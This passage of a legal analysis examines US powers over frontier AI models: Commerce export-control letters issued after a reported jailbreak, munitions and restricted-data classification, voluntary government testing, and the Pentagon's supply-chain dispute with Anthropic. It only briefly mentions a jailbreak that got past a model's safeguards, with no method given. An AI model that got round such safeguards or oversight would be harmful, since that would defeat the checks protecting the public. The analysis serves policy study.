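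The essay also suggests that Anthropic might have relied on the exclusion for published software, since so many people had used Fable 5. That argument is hard to combine with the claim that users never receive the software. The government has a similar difficulty, because if answering a prompt releases the model, then Anthropic had released it to the general public three days before the letter arrived.

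### Is using a model a "release"?

The BIS opinions on cloud services favour Anthropic here, as does the bureau's refusal to treat potential access to technology as a release. Rozenshtein adds that the House saw a need to pass the Remote Access Security Act in January, and Mayer Brown reads the pending bill as a sign that BIS would need new authority to control remote access. The government can answer that legislators often pass bills to settle a legal doubt, and that a bill passed by one chamber is not law. Both points are fair, but the second does not affect the bureau's own opinions.

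The government has a stronger argument if it relies on the model's answers instead of the model itself. Some answers may contain information necessary to develop or use controlled items, such as certain tools for cyberattacks, and sending such an answer to a foreigner releases that information. If the filters cannot reliably stop these answers, blocking all foreign access might be the only safe course. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce would have to justify the ban as preventive, and so would have to win the factual argument about whether the safeguards work.

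The Harvard essay replies that Lutnick required a licence for the models and did not mention individual answers or any controlled item they might help someone build. Answers that nobody has requested yet also look like "potential access". A preventive ban is also a crude remedy when the company can retrain a filter in two weeks, as Anthropic did.

The letter had a strong legal basis for restricting one small group, the foreign employees who could open the weight files. Restricting them was probably also the most harmful part of the letter, since some of them may have been needed to repair the safeguards. McGuire recalled that the Biden administration had generally exempted emerging technologies from the deemed-export rule because of its effect on American business.

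Commerce could also have acted without treating access as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls*, a 2021 rule, restricts what US persons may do in connection with military-intelligence end users, even where the item is outside the EAR. Officials could have told Anthropic that serving such users required a licence. That would not have affected customers in Toronto, but Anthropic would have had to work out which accounts belonged to Chinese or Russian intelligence.

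### Can a country-specific rule support a worldwide requirement?

The government's argument under section 744.22 is about diversion. An intelligence service can open an account through a front company in a third country or borrow one from a contractor, and Anthropic had no reliable way of telling who its users were. A licence requirement for Russia alone would not stop the GRU from reaching a model through Cyprus. BIS used similar reasoning in November for chips going to Malaysia and Singapore. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave BIS some factual basis for finding a risk.

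But almost any software could be diverted in this way. If that were enough, the list of countries would have no effect, and BIS could use a rule about military intelligence to require licenses for any American online service anywhere in the world. The power also covers only "specific exports", a phrase that does not easily describe every export to everyone. Under Section 744.22(e), BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial, so even a Canadian dentist's request to use Fable 5 would be presumptively refused. Mayer Brown found no precedent for a requirement this broad on these grounds. The November chip rule, by contrast, named the countries it covered and gave its reasons in public.

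Section 4817 is the better basis for a worldwide requirement, but even it obliges the Secretary to consider which countries already face restrictions and the technology's likely uses and users. A requirement that applies equally to Canada and North Korea shows little sign that the Secretary did so.

### Who could check the decision?

Very few people in the government had to approve the letter. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that it had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but they do not have to sign off on an is-informed letter.

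That answer works for section 744.22 but fits poorly with section 4817, which begins with an interagency process and lets the Secretary set the level of control "in coordination with" other departments. Kessler's testimony therefore weakens the broader of the two grounds.

Members also asked who had judged the models dangerous. Kessler would not confirm that Jassy had called the White House, and said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that CAISI, elsewhere in the department, handled that function. Anthropic says CAISI also admired the safeguards. CAISI may have judged the abilities dangerous and the safeguards strong, but nobody outside the government can check whether it did.

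Courts had little room to intervene because section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts dual-use controls from ordinary judicial review. Nobody could ask a judge to strike down the letter as arbitrary or unsupported by evidence. Challengers could still claim that officials had exceeded their statutory powers or violated the Constitution, but judges set a high bar for such claims, and the factual dispute about the jailbreak would barely come up in them.

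The exemption does not cover the separate notice-and-comment step that Congress wrote into section 4817. A plaintiff could therefore argue that a Secretary who skips that step has exceeded the statute, and courts can still hear that kind of claim.

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds drafting tools for lawyers on Anthropic's models, was the first customer to try to overturn the directive, and its suit was the first attempt by anyone. It sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, so the letter covered them directly. Legion asked the court to set the directive aside and planned to seek a preliminary injunction in the meantime, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), it claimed that the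 government had exceeded ECRA, the emergency-powers statute and the Administrative Procedure Act. The ECRA claim looks the most promising, because section 4821 blocks most of the Administrative Procedure Act claim and Lutnick had not based the letter on the emergency-powers statute.

No judge ruled on the order. Access to Fable 5 returned eight days after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case in July, according to its lawyers at Spencer Fane in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Anthropic was not a party to the case. It had publicly disagreed with the order and argued for a statutory process instead, but it complied and negotiated. It had good reasons to settle quickly, because it had a stock-market flotation ahead and was already suing the Pentagon in a separate case.

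This is likely to happen again. A company that loses its main product for two weeks will usually find it cheaper to make promises than to litigate, and the government can end any case that is going badly for it by withdrawing the letter.

### What precedent remains

The case left no court precedent or published rule, and BIS has not said that using a model over the internet is an export. When BIS acted against rented computing power in November, it put the licence requirement on the chips. This method was more cautious than Lutnick's and avoided the question of whether remote access is an export.

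Lutnick conceded nothing about the law either. He withdrew the controls because the risk had changed, and he kept the right to reimpose them. Spencer Fane notes that the 30 June letter sets no criteria for reimposing them and gives Anthropic no notice, hearing or appeal. The firm had represented Legion and is hardly neutral, but its description matches the quoted text.

The halt still serves as a demonstration to companies, and they have noticed. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the committee that developers now know about the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model's spread if they stay outside the voluntary testing arrangements in Executive Order 14409. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, had asked whether the government could compel the next developer to cooperate. Kessler's answer is doubtful as a statement of law, for the reasons above, but he is probably right about how a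 company with hundreds of millions of users will behave.

Commerce could improve how it uses this power without new legislation. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS identify the technical features that concern it and publish them under 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list for items that have no permanent entry yet. Developers would then know the threshold before they launched. Kessler said he expected more rules on frontier releases, but he also told the committee he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

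The June reasoning would affect open-weight models most harshly. McGuire said that, taking the incident at face value, he could not see how the government could permit an open release of a model with Mythos's abilities.

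## What powers would a weapons classification give the US government?

If the law had already classed Anthropic's models as weapons, officials would hardly have needed the weakest argument behind the June 2026 letter, that answering a foreigner's prompt is an export. The State Department could class a model as a weapon by listing it as a munition, and the Energy Department could try to treat what a model contains or produces as nuclear secrets. Existing laws on weapons of mass destruction (WMD) mostly regulate people and barely apply to models.

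### The test for a munition

The U.S. Code's *Control of arms exports and imports* lets the President designate munitions, a power the President has delegated to the State Department. An article is a munition if an entry on the United States Munitions List describes it, or if it performs as well as something on the list. The *Policy on designating or determining defense articles and services* in the Code of Federal Regulations also lets the department add an article that provides "a critical military or intelligence advantage" that warrants control. Until such an article has its own entry, it goes into Category XXI, which covers whatever the other twenty categories leave out. One official, the director of the Office of Defense Trade Controls Policy, decides what goes there.

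Category XXI of the US Munitions List is the obvious place for a general-purpose model. The *General Policies and Processes* in the Code of Federal Regulations direct officials to consider an article's function and performance, and the controls that other countries place on it. Intended use alone is not a factor, so the Pentagon's use of a commercial chatbot doesn't make it a munition, and a developer can't keep a model off the list by pointing to its civilian customers.

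A model that finds serious software flaws faster than experts do would help an intelligence agency, and a government lawyer could reasonably call that advantage critical. Comparison with other countries weighs against classifying the model as a weapon, since the Wassenaar lists have no entry for general-purpose models. The advantage may also be brief, because rivals usually catch up with a frontier model within months. Officials would then have to keep raising the threshold or keep defending a control on something widely available. *Department of State Issues Final Rule, Effective Sept. 15, 2025, Updating ITAR* (Wise, Leonard and Schlegel, 2025) reports that the State Department took some anti-jamming equipment for satellite navigation off the US Munitions List because it no longer gave a critical advantage. Removing an item takes longer than adding one, because the statute requires 30 days'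 notice to Congress before a removal.

The State Department can add an item quickly because a deputy assistant secretary may temporarily change any part of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), without public comment, in the interest of security and foreign policy. These temporary changes can last for years. In 2015 the department noticed that exporters might read a revised entry as leaving out certain intelligence-analysis software, so it put the software back for six months. It has renewed the change ever since, and the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2026), a rule published in August, extends it until August 2028.

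A listing of frontier models could therefore come almost as fast as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter did. The listing would at least be public, since the department publishes changes to the list in the Federal Register.

### Models adapted for weapons

Some AI models are already munitions. The entry that the State Department renewed in August covers software "specially designed for intelligence purposes" that analyses the electromagnetic spectrum. A model trained to pick out enemy radar from intercepted signals would probably qualify. Another entry covers flight-control systems that let drones swarm.

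Friling Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* lists targeting, weapons guidance and electronic warfare as functions that are hard to separate from the weapon they serve. The firm says model weights may be controlled if they reflect the characteristics of a controlled system, as may training data that records how a listed weapon performs. Friling Law sells compliance advice, so it has some reason to read the rules broadly, but the regulations support it on these points. The Code of Federal Regulations defines *technical data* as information, in any form, that is required to design, develop or produce a defence article.

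The general-purpose model on which a weapon's software is built normally stays outside the ITAR, because the regulations' definition of "specially designed" excludes software that its makers developed for use with both listed and unlisted products. If a defence contractor fine-tunes a commercial model to steer a missile, the fine-tuned copy is a munition and the original remains a commercial product.

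No rule specifies how much adaptation crosses this line. A company that is unsure can ask the State Department, which consults the Defense and Commerce departments and promises a preliminary answer within ten working days. A company that disagrees with the decision can appeal within the State Department, first to a deputy assistant secretary and then to the assistant secretary.

### What a listing would change

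**Online access.** The ITAR regulate services as well as goods and data. Under *22 C.F.R. § 120.50*, performing a defence service for a foreign person is an export, even inside the United States, and helping a foreign person use a defence article is a defence service. If a model were on the US Munitions List, giving a customer in Oslo a working account would look very much like a defence service. The company could answer that it operates the model itself and sends the customer only text. That argument is reasonable, but much weaker than the one Anthropic had under the dual-use rules, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had said in writing that hosted software isn't exported.

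**Foreign staff.** The ITAR count every citizenship a person has ever held, while the dual-use rules count only the latest citizenship or residency. If a researcher in San Francisco on a work visa was a Chinese citizen before she became a British one, showing controlled technology to her is an export to Britain under the dual-use rules, but to both Britain and China under the ITAR. US permanent residents are exempt under both sets of rules, but a frontier laboratory would probably still lose some of its researchers, at least until licences were granted.

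The State Department's policy is to deny munitions licences for China, along with Russia, Iran and several other countries, and the ITAR's exemptions don't apply to them. Congress suspended munitions licences for China after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and the President can lift the suspension only by reporting to Congress. Anyone who learns of an actual or proposed transfer of a munition to one of these countries must tell the State Department immediately, so an AI provider that found a Chinese user behind a false address would have to report its own transfer.

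**Open release.** Publishing something normally frees it from the dual-use rules. The ITAR exclude information "in the public domain", but Just Security's essay on model outputs points out that this exclusion depends on specific channels, such as bookshops, libraries and university research that is ordinarily published. The State Department has also argued that nobody may put controlled technical data into the public domain without its permission. On that view, a developer would commit a violation by posting a listed model's weights without permission. This is probably the biggest practical difference between the two regimes, since BIS can stop an open release only by acting beforehand.

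A weapons classification would extend US control to products built on the model, because a munition remains a munition when built into another product. If a German carmaker ran the model's weights inside its cars, the State Department would have authority over sales of the cars.

The State Department can revoke a licence without notice whenever it thinks this is "advisable". It must give reasons only as far as security and foreign policy allow. The holder then has 30 days to ask for reconsideration.

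The ITAR give the government little power inside the United States. A manufacturer has to register even if it never exports, but it may sell to Americans without a licence. The ITAR set no safety standard, though officials could attach conditions to export licences. An American could therefore legally go on using a listed model, but in practice the provider would have to know who its users were, and Anthropic did not know this in June.

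### Court review of a listing

The arms export statute bars courts from reviewing the designation of items as defence articles "in regulations", so a court could not decide whether a chatbot gives a critical advantage. The State Department also treats the whole arms export system as a foreign affairs function, exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law under which companies challenge agency decisions.

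The words "in regulations" leave some room for judicial review. In *United States v. Pulungan* (2009), a federal appeals court reversed a conviction over rifle scopes that officials had treated as munitions based on an unpublished decision. The court held that the bar on review covers the contents of the published list, not an official's private decision that a particular product falls within it. A company could raise the same objection to a Category XXI decision sent to it by letter. A published rule covering models above some threshold would be much safer for the government.

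Constitutional claims also survive, and the early encryption cases depended on one of them, free speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) calls the status of weights unclear and recommends building speech protections into any licensing system regardless. *Governing AI R&D* also predicts that courts will demand clear authority from Congress before an agency restricts model releases. That argument would have some force against designating a product that hundreds of millions of people use, though the government would answer that Congress deliberately left the contents of the list to the President.

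### Is a model "restricted data"?

Information normally becomes secret when officials decide to classify it, but nuclear weapons information is secret from the moment it is created. The Atomic Energy Act's category of restricted data, as the Department of Energy defines it, covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy, except data that officials have declassified or removed from the category. Lawyers call this data "born secret" because the category applies no matter who created it. For example, according to Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?*, the government classified the work of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a bomb on paper from public sources in 1976.

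The Energy Department's own regulations limit classification more than the statute does. *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets officials classify new information only if its release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk to national defence. They must consider whether knowledgeable people already know it, and they can't classify it if there is significant doubt about the need. The regulations presume that basic science is open and detailed weapon designs are secret. For information that a private party generated, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must personally sign the decision, and the department must announce it in the Federal Register, though without details.

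In AI, the rules apply most clearly to a model's answers. If a chatbot wrote out a detailed, workable weapon design, the text would fall within the statutory definition. The provider couldn't defend itself by showing that every fact in the design was already public, because the court in *United States v. The Progressive* accepted that combining public facts could reveal a secret.

Zhang and Henderson go further and suggest that open weights might themselves be born secret if users can retrieve nuclear information from them. They think closed weights might not be, because the provider can filter the output. The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* gives this argument some support, since it covers anyone who holds "information involving or incorporating" such data. It also lists a "model" alongside sketches and photographs, but Congress meant physical models.

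The better reading is that the present text doesn't cover a model merely because it can work out a secret. A capable physicist can do the same without being treated as classified information. The case for coverage is stronger if a developer trained the model on actual weapons data, or if testers could reliably extract a particular secret design from its weights. Even then, the department's regulations are written for officials examining identifiable information, and no one can locate the part of a frontier model that holds a given fact. Classifying the whole model would require the Secretary's signature and would bar staff without security clearance from working on it.

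If officials did take that step, they would have strong powers. Zhang and Henderson note that the department can subpoena a developer to evaluate its model's outputs. Under the U.S. Code's *Injunction proceedings*, the Attorney General can ask a court to stop a person who "is about to engage" in a violation, which could include publishing weights. This route gives a company more protection than the munitions list does, because a judge has to grant the order. Mark and Scher, who see the act as a precedent for classifying AI research, say a direct ban on publishing research would survive only if the threat were direct, immediate and irreparable.

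Prosecution would be harder because the main offence requires intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or reason to believe that the data will be used that way. Zhang and Henderson argue that developers who publicly warn about nuclear risks from their models supply evidence of "reason to believe". That argument seems weak when the developer has also built a filter. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes one, developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after the nuclear arsenal. In a preliminary test on synthetic prompts, the filter caught 94.8% of weapons queries and flagged no harmless ones. The agency had to withhold some classified information even from Anthropic, so a company acting alone can't know exactly which answers are forbidden.

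Under the U.S. Code's *Receipt of Restricted Data* and the sections printed with it, present and former government contractors commit a lesser offence if they knowingly pass restricted data to unauthorised people, whatever their purpose. Most leading American AI developers are in this group. The maximum fine is $12,500.

Biology and computer security have no equivalent of restricted data. The Amazon researchers' work on Fable 5 concerned software flaws, so the Energy Department would have had no role, however dangerous the model was. In the nuclear field, federal law may also override state law. Zhang and Henderson think the Atomic Energy Act could override parts of legislation such as California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on catastrophic AI harms that the governor vetoed.

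### Help for foreign nuclear programmes

The Energy Department also controls nuclear know-how that is not secret. Its rules (10 CFR Part 810) implement a section of the Atomic Energy Act that forbids anyone to take part, directly or indirectly, in producing special nuclear material abroad without permission. The department gives standing permission for most civil nuclear work with listed friendly countries. Work with other countries, including China and Russia, needs individual authorisation from the Secretary of Energy and the State Department's agreement.

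Part 810 covers technical assistance as well as documents, including transfers to foreign nationals inside the United States. It excludes publicly available information, so a chatbot can explain reactor physics to a student in Shanghai. A chatbot that gave an engineer there unpublished details of how to build an enrichment plant might well be transferring controlled technology, and the provider would be responsible. But the test is whether someone has helped a nuclear activity, and a general-purpose model is not itself nuclear technology. A model that a reactor company had trained on its own design files could be.

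### Patents and ordinary secrecy

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government stop private inventors from disclosing their inventions, even if they have never worked for it. If a defence agency advises that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the patent office orders the applicant to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. Each order lasts a year, and officials can renew it indefinitely. Around 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years. The inventor can appeal to the Commerce Secretary and claim compensation, in court if necessary.

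The act applies only to people who apply for patents. AI companies protect weights as trade secrets, and a company that feared an order could protect a training method the same way. The act would therefore help officials catch an unusually dangerous technique only if its inventors applied for a patent.

Ordinary security classification has a similar gap. Executive Order 13526, which sets the rules for "confidential", "secret" and "top secret", applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it. The government can therefore classify a version of a model that a company trains on classified files for the Defense Department, but not the company's commercial model, however sensitive its abilities. The government could try to gain control of the commercial model by contract, but the company could refuse.

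### Weapons of mass destruction

The catch-all controls in the dual-use rules already cover model weights, so a company would need a licence to send even a weak model to a buyer it knew was working on a nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapon.

The rule on US persons is more useful against hosted models, since it applies even when nothing is exported. It prohibits "support", which includes any service that the person knows may assist a chemical or biological weapons programme, or a nuclear or missile programme of the kinds the rules describe. If a provider's safety team reads a user's logs, realises that the user is working on a pathogen for use as a weapon, and leaves the account open, the company has probably broken the rule. It is harder to show that a provider broke the rule if it never looks at its logs, but it could still have done so.

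These rules do not determine what a company may build or sell in general. BIS could send an is-informed letter under them, but a ban on all foreign users would be as hard to justify as it was in June.

Criminal law is narrower still. Federal statutes make it a crime to develop or possess a biological or chemical weapon, to knowingly help others do so, or to knowingly support a foreign terrorist power's programme for weapons of mass destruction. The statute closest to what a chatbot does is section 842(p) of Title 18, which covers information about making or using explosives and weapons of mass destruction. It is a crime to distribute such information with the intent that someone use it in a federal crime of violence, or to give it to a particular person while knowing that the recipient intends such a crime.

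A prosecutor would find it very hard to use section 842(p) against an AI developer. The developer offers its service to the public, wants nobody to commit violence with it, and usually doesn't know what any one user intends. A model can't legally form criminal intent, so the prosecutor would have to prove that an employee had it. A user who meant to build a weapon would be easy to charge, and his chat history would be good evidence. The chemical and biological statutes also allow injunctions, but only against the prohibited conduct or preparation for it.

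Defendants under these laws get everything that a listed manufacturer lacks: a public charge, a jury, and proof beyond reasonable doubt.

### Penalties

The maximum sentences are severe, but for individuals and companies alike they depend on what a prosecutor can prove about someone's state of mind.

| Law | State of mind required | Maximum criminal penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Arms Export Control Act (munitions) | Wilful violation | 20 years and $1 million |
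| Restricted data, main offence | Intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | Life |
| Restricted data, main offence | Reason to believe the data will be used that way | 10 years |
| Part 810 | Wilful violation | 10 years, or life with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Wilful disclosure, knowing of the order | 2 years and $10,000 |
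| Dual-use rules, including WMD uses | Wilful violation | 20 years and $1 million |
| Biological weapons | Knowledge | Life |
| Chemical weapons | Knowledge | Life, or death if someone is killed |
| Distributing weapons information | Intent or knowledge of a planned violent crime | 20 years |

Civil penalties under the export laws do not require such proof. The maximum is about $1.27 million per violation for munitions and about $375,000 for dual-use items, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more. If a model were on the Munitions List, the State Department could argue that each foreign account was a separate violation. A court might not accept that count, but the argument would create a large financial risk for a provider with a million foreign accounts.

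## What can the US government do while a model counts as commercial?

No US agency has put a general-purpose model on the munitions list or treated one as a nuclear secret. Officials who worry about an American model can ask its developer to cooperate, use the government's buying power, or use laws that apply to every business. Outside export controls, they have no quick way to make a company hold a model back.

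### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can test a model only if the developer agrees, because no statute gives it a right of access. The center began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. The blog post *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, and argues that these agreements are becoming a practical checkpoint that serious developers find hard to skip.

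President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026, ten days before Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. The order gives the leading role to a different agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence. The NSA's director uses classified tests to decide which models are "covered frontier models". The Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security design the scheme, and they consult the Commerce Department through the standards institute that houses CAISI.

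A developer can ask whether its model is covered and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the company and officials choose together. A draft from May allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Trump set no limit on how long the public might wait after the partners get the model.

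The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but unusually good at designing pathogens would fall outside the scheme. The threshold is also secret. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* says developers should expect to have to talk with the government to learn whether their models qualify. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a rough screen based on computing power or capability. That seems sensible, since a published screen would reveal little about the tests.

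Trump also wrote that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. This promise is weaker than it sounds because it limits only that section, and elsewhere in the order Trump preserved agencies' existing powers under other laws and denied everyone a right to enforce the order in court. Lutnick's letter did not breach the text of the promise, though it was hard to reconcile with its spirit.

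### Does the voluntary framework work as a licence?

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In September a group of advocacy organisations asked Trump to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026), but a month later it was still secret. In *The Many Open Questions*, Adam Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether a developer that joins may still share models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute also evaluates American models.

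Conner works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which the think tank published in August, he argues that officials now decide what standards a powerful model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, and that this is in effect licensing.

His best evidence is OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned an open launch, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced this as "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. OpenAI was legally free to refuse the government's request, but it had just seen Anthropic lose its main product for refusing.

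This is good evidence that officials could delay a release without a licensing law, but weaker evidence about the framework, which did not exist until August. OpenAI was probably responding to the threat of another export letter. If so, the framework's force depends on whether companies still believe in that threat, and a court ruling against such letters would weaken the framework.

*A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, from the newsletter hightechir, suggests that companies might join even without a threat, because officials help choose the partners who get early access and taking part can therefore be a commercial advantage. It also raises the possibility that the framework becomes irrelevant without compulsion.

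An ordinary licensing law would give companies more protection than they have now, normally through published criteria, a written decision and an appeal. Conner worries that without these, a president could hold back one company's model while approving a rival's, or give one political party early access before an election. He offers these as hypotheticals and has no evidence that either has happened. He also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

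### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and commits the companies to internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories described it as "morally binding" and left room for federal legislation later, according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

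Nobody can sue a company for breaking the accord itself. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, has long treated broken public promises about privacy as deceptive practices. It could try the same with a company that advertised audits and then did not carry them out.

The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) reports that Trump also signed an order that day telling federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The order did not change the legal definition of AI, because a president cannot amend a statute by executive order. Since 2020 a federal statute has defined artificial intelligence, roughly, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, which covers a spam filter as well as a frontier model. The new name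 therefore does not move any model into a different category or give officials new power.

### The Pentagon as a customer

The government can set conditions on what it buys and can stop buying. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, used this power to pressure Anthropic to drop limits on military use of its models.

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The terms for military users always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two, saying that the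 models were not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not anticipated AI.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply its models without the restrictions. He said that otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

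A supply chain risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems without following the usual procedures for barring a contractor. Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court.

Section 3252 of Title 10 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August Lin ruled that Hegseth had used it unlawfully. The government had set out its whole rationale in a four-page memorandum, and its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings outsiders cannot inspect. That left the claim that Anthropic could not be trusted, which was based largely on its public criticism, and Lin held that the government had punished the company for its speech. She also found that the statute did not let Hegseth order contractors to cut off all dealings with Anthropic,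 but she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

Thayer (2026) disagrees with the ruling in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. He argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a mission-critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That is a fair reason for the Pentagon to buy elsewhere, which Lin allowed, but a weaker reason for a contractor to lose access to Claude for work unrelated to the military.

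Section 4713 of Title 41, which Congress passed in 2018, is worded more broadly and covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. On 25 September a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing military functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

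The judges disagreed over whether the law requires bad intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read "manipulate" neutrally, to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, so a supplier's motives did not matter. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress was concerned with deliberate subversion by deceptive means. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor becomes a risk merely by being willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department finds unreasonable. CCIA is a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but it quotes both opinions.

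The words around "manipulate" mostly describe hostile acts, which favours Henderson, but "any person" favours the majority. The facts in Lin's case make the danger look smaller than the majority feared, because Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Any manipulation would have to be in a new version, and the Pentagon tests new versions before using them.

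Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The case was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under section 4713 still stands because the court refused in April to suspend it.

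The supply chain risk designation reaches only Pentagon work. Wiley Rein's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* records that government lawyers, discussing section 3252, accepted that contractors could keep using Claude for other customers. A designation cannot take a model away from the public or require its developer to make it safer, but it can frighten a company with many government customers. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

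The two disputes pushed Anthropic in opposite directions. In February the Pentagon threatened the company for keeping restrictions on its models, and in June the Commerce Department stopped two of the models because it thought their safeguards were too weak.

### The Defense Production Act

In February, Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President require a company to accept an order he considers necessary for national defence and fill it ahead of other customers' orders. A company that wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000, and an individual up to a year in prison. Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it every few years. Lin treated the threat as evidence against the government, because an order would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the designation meant that it was dangerous.

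The government could most easily defend an order for an existing model on its existing terms. Under the Defense Production Act, the Pentagon could probably require Anthropic to supply the version of Claude it already sells to national security agencies, and to do so before filling other orders. The act covers services as well as goods, so it would not matter much whether a model was a product.

An order for the same model without the usage limits would be more legally doubtful. The Commerce Department's rules let a company reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale". Anthropic could argue that its ban on autonomous weapons was such a term, since every military user had accepted it. The government could reply that the phrase covers matters like price and delivery, and that a supplier cannot use its own terms to defeat a law meant to override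 its preferences. Both arguments are plausible, and no court has decided between them for AI. Removing the limits on military use would be simple in practice, because they were purely contractual and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

The government would have the most trouble ordering a company to train a new model that behaved differently, because the same rules let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply. The company would also argue that the First Amendment protects its choices about how a model responds as expression.

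The president can also use the act to collect information. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under it that required reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that the AI Diffusion Rule later used. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A president could restore the requirement without a new statute, and officials would at least learn which models were coming.

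The Defense Production Act is poorly suited to stopping a model's release. Commerce Department rules allow directives that tell a company to stop making something, but those directives exist to free up supplies for defence. Congress also barred the President from using these powers to control general distribution in the civilian market unless he finds that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. Officials would struggle to call a model scarce when their concern was that too many people could use it.

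### State law, consumer protection and lawsuits

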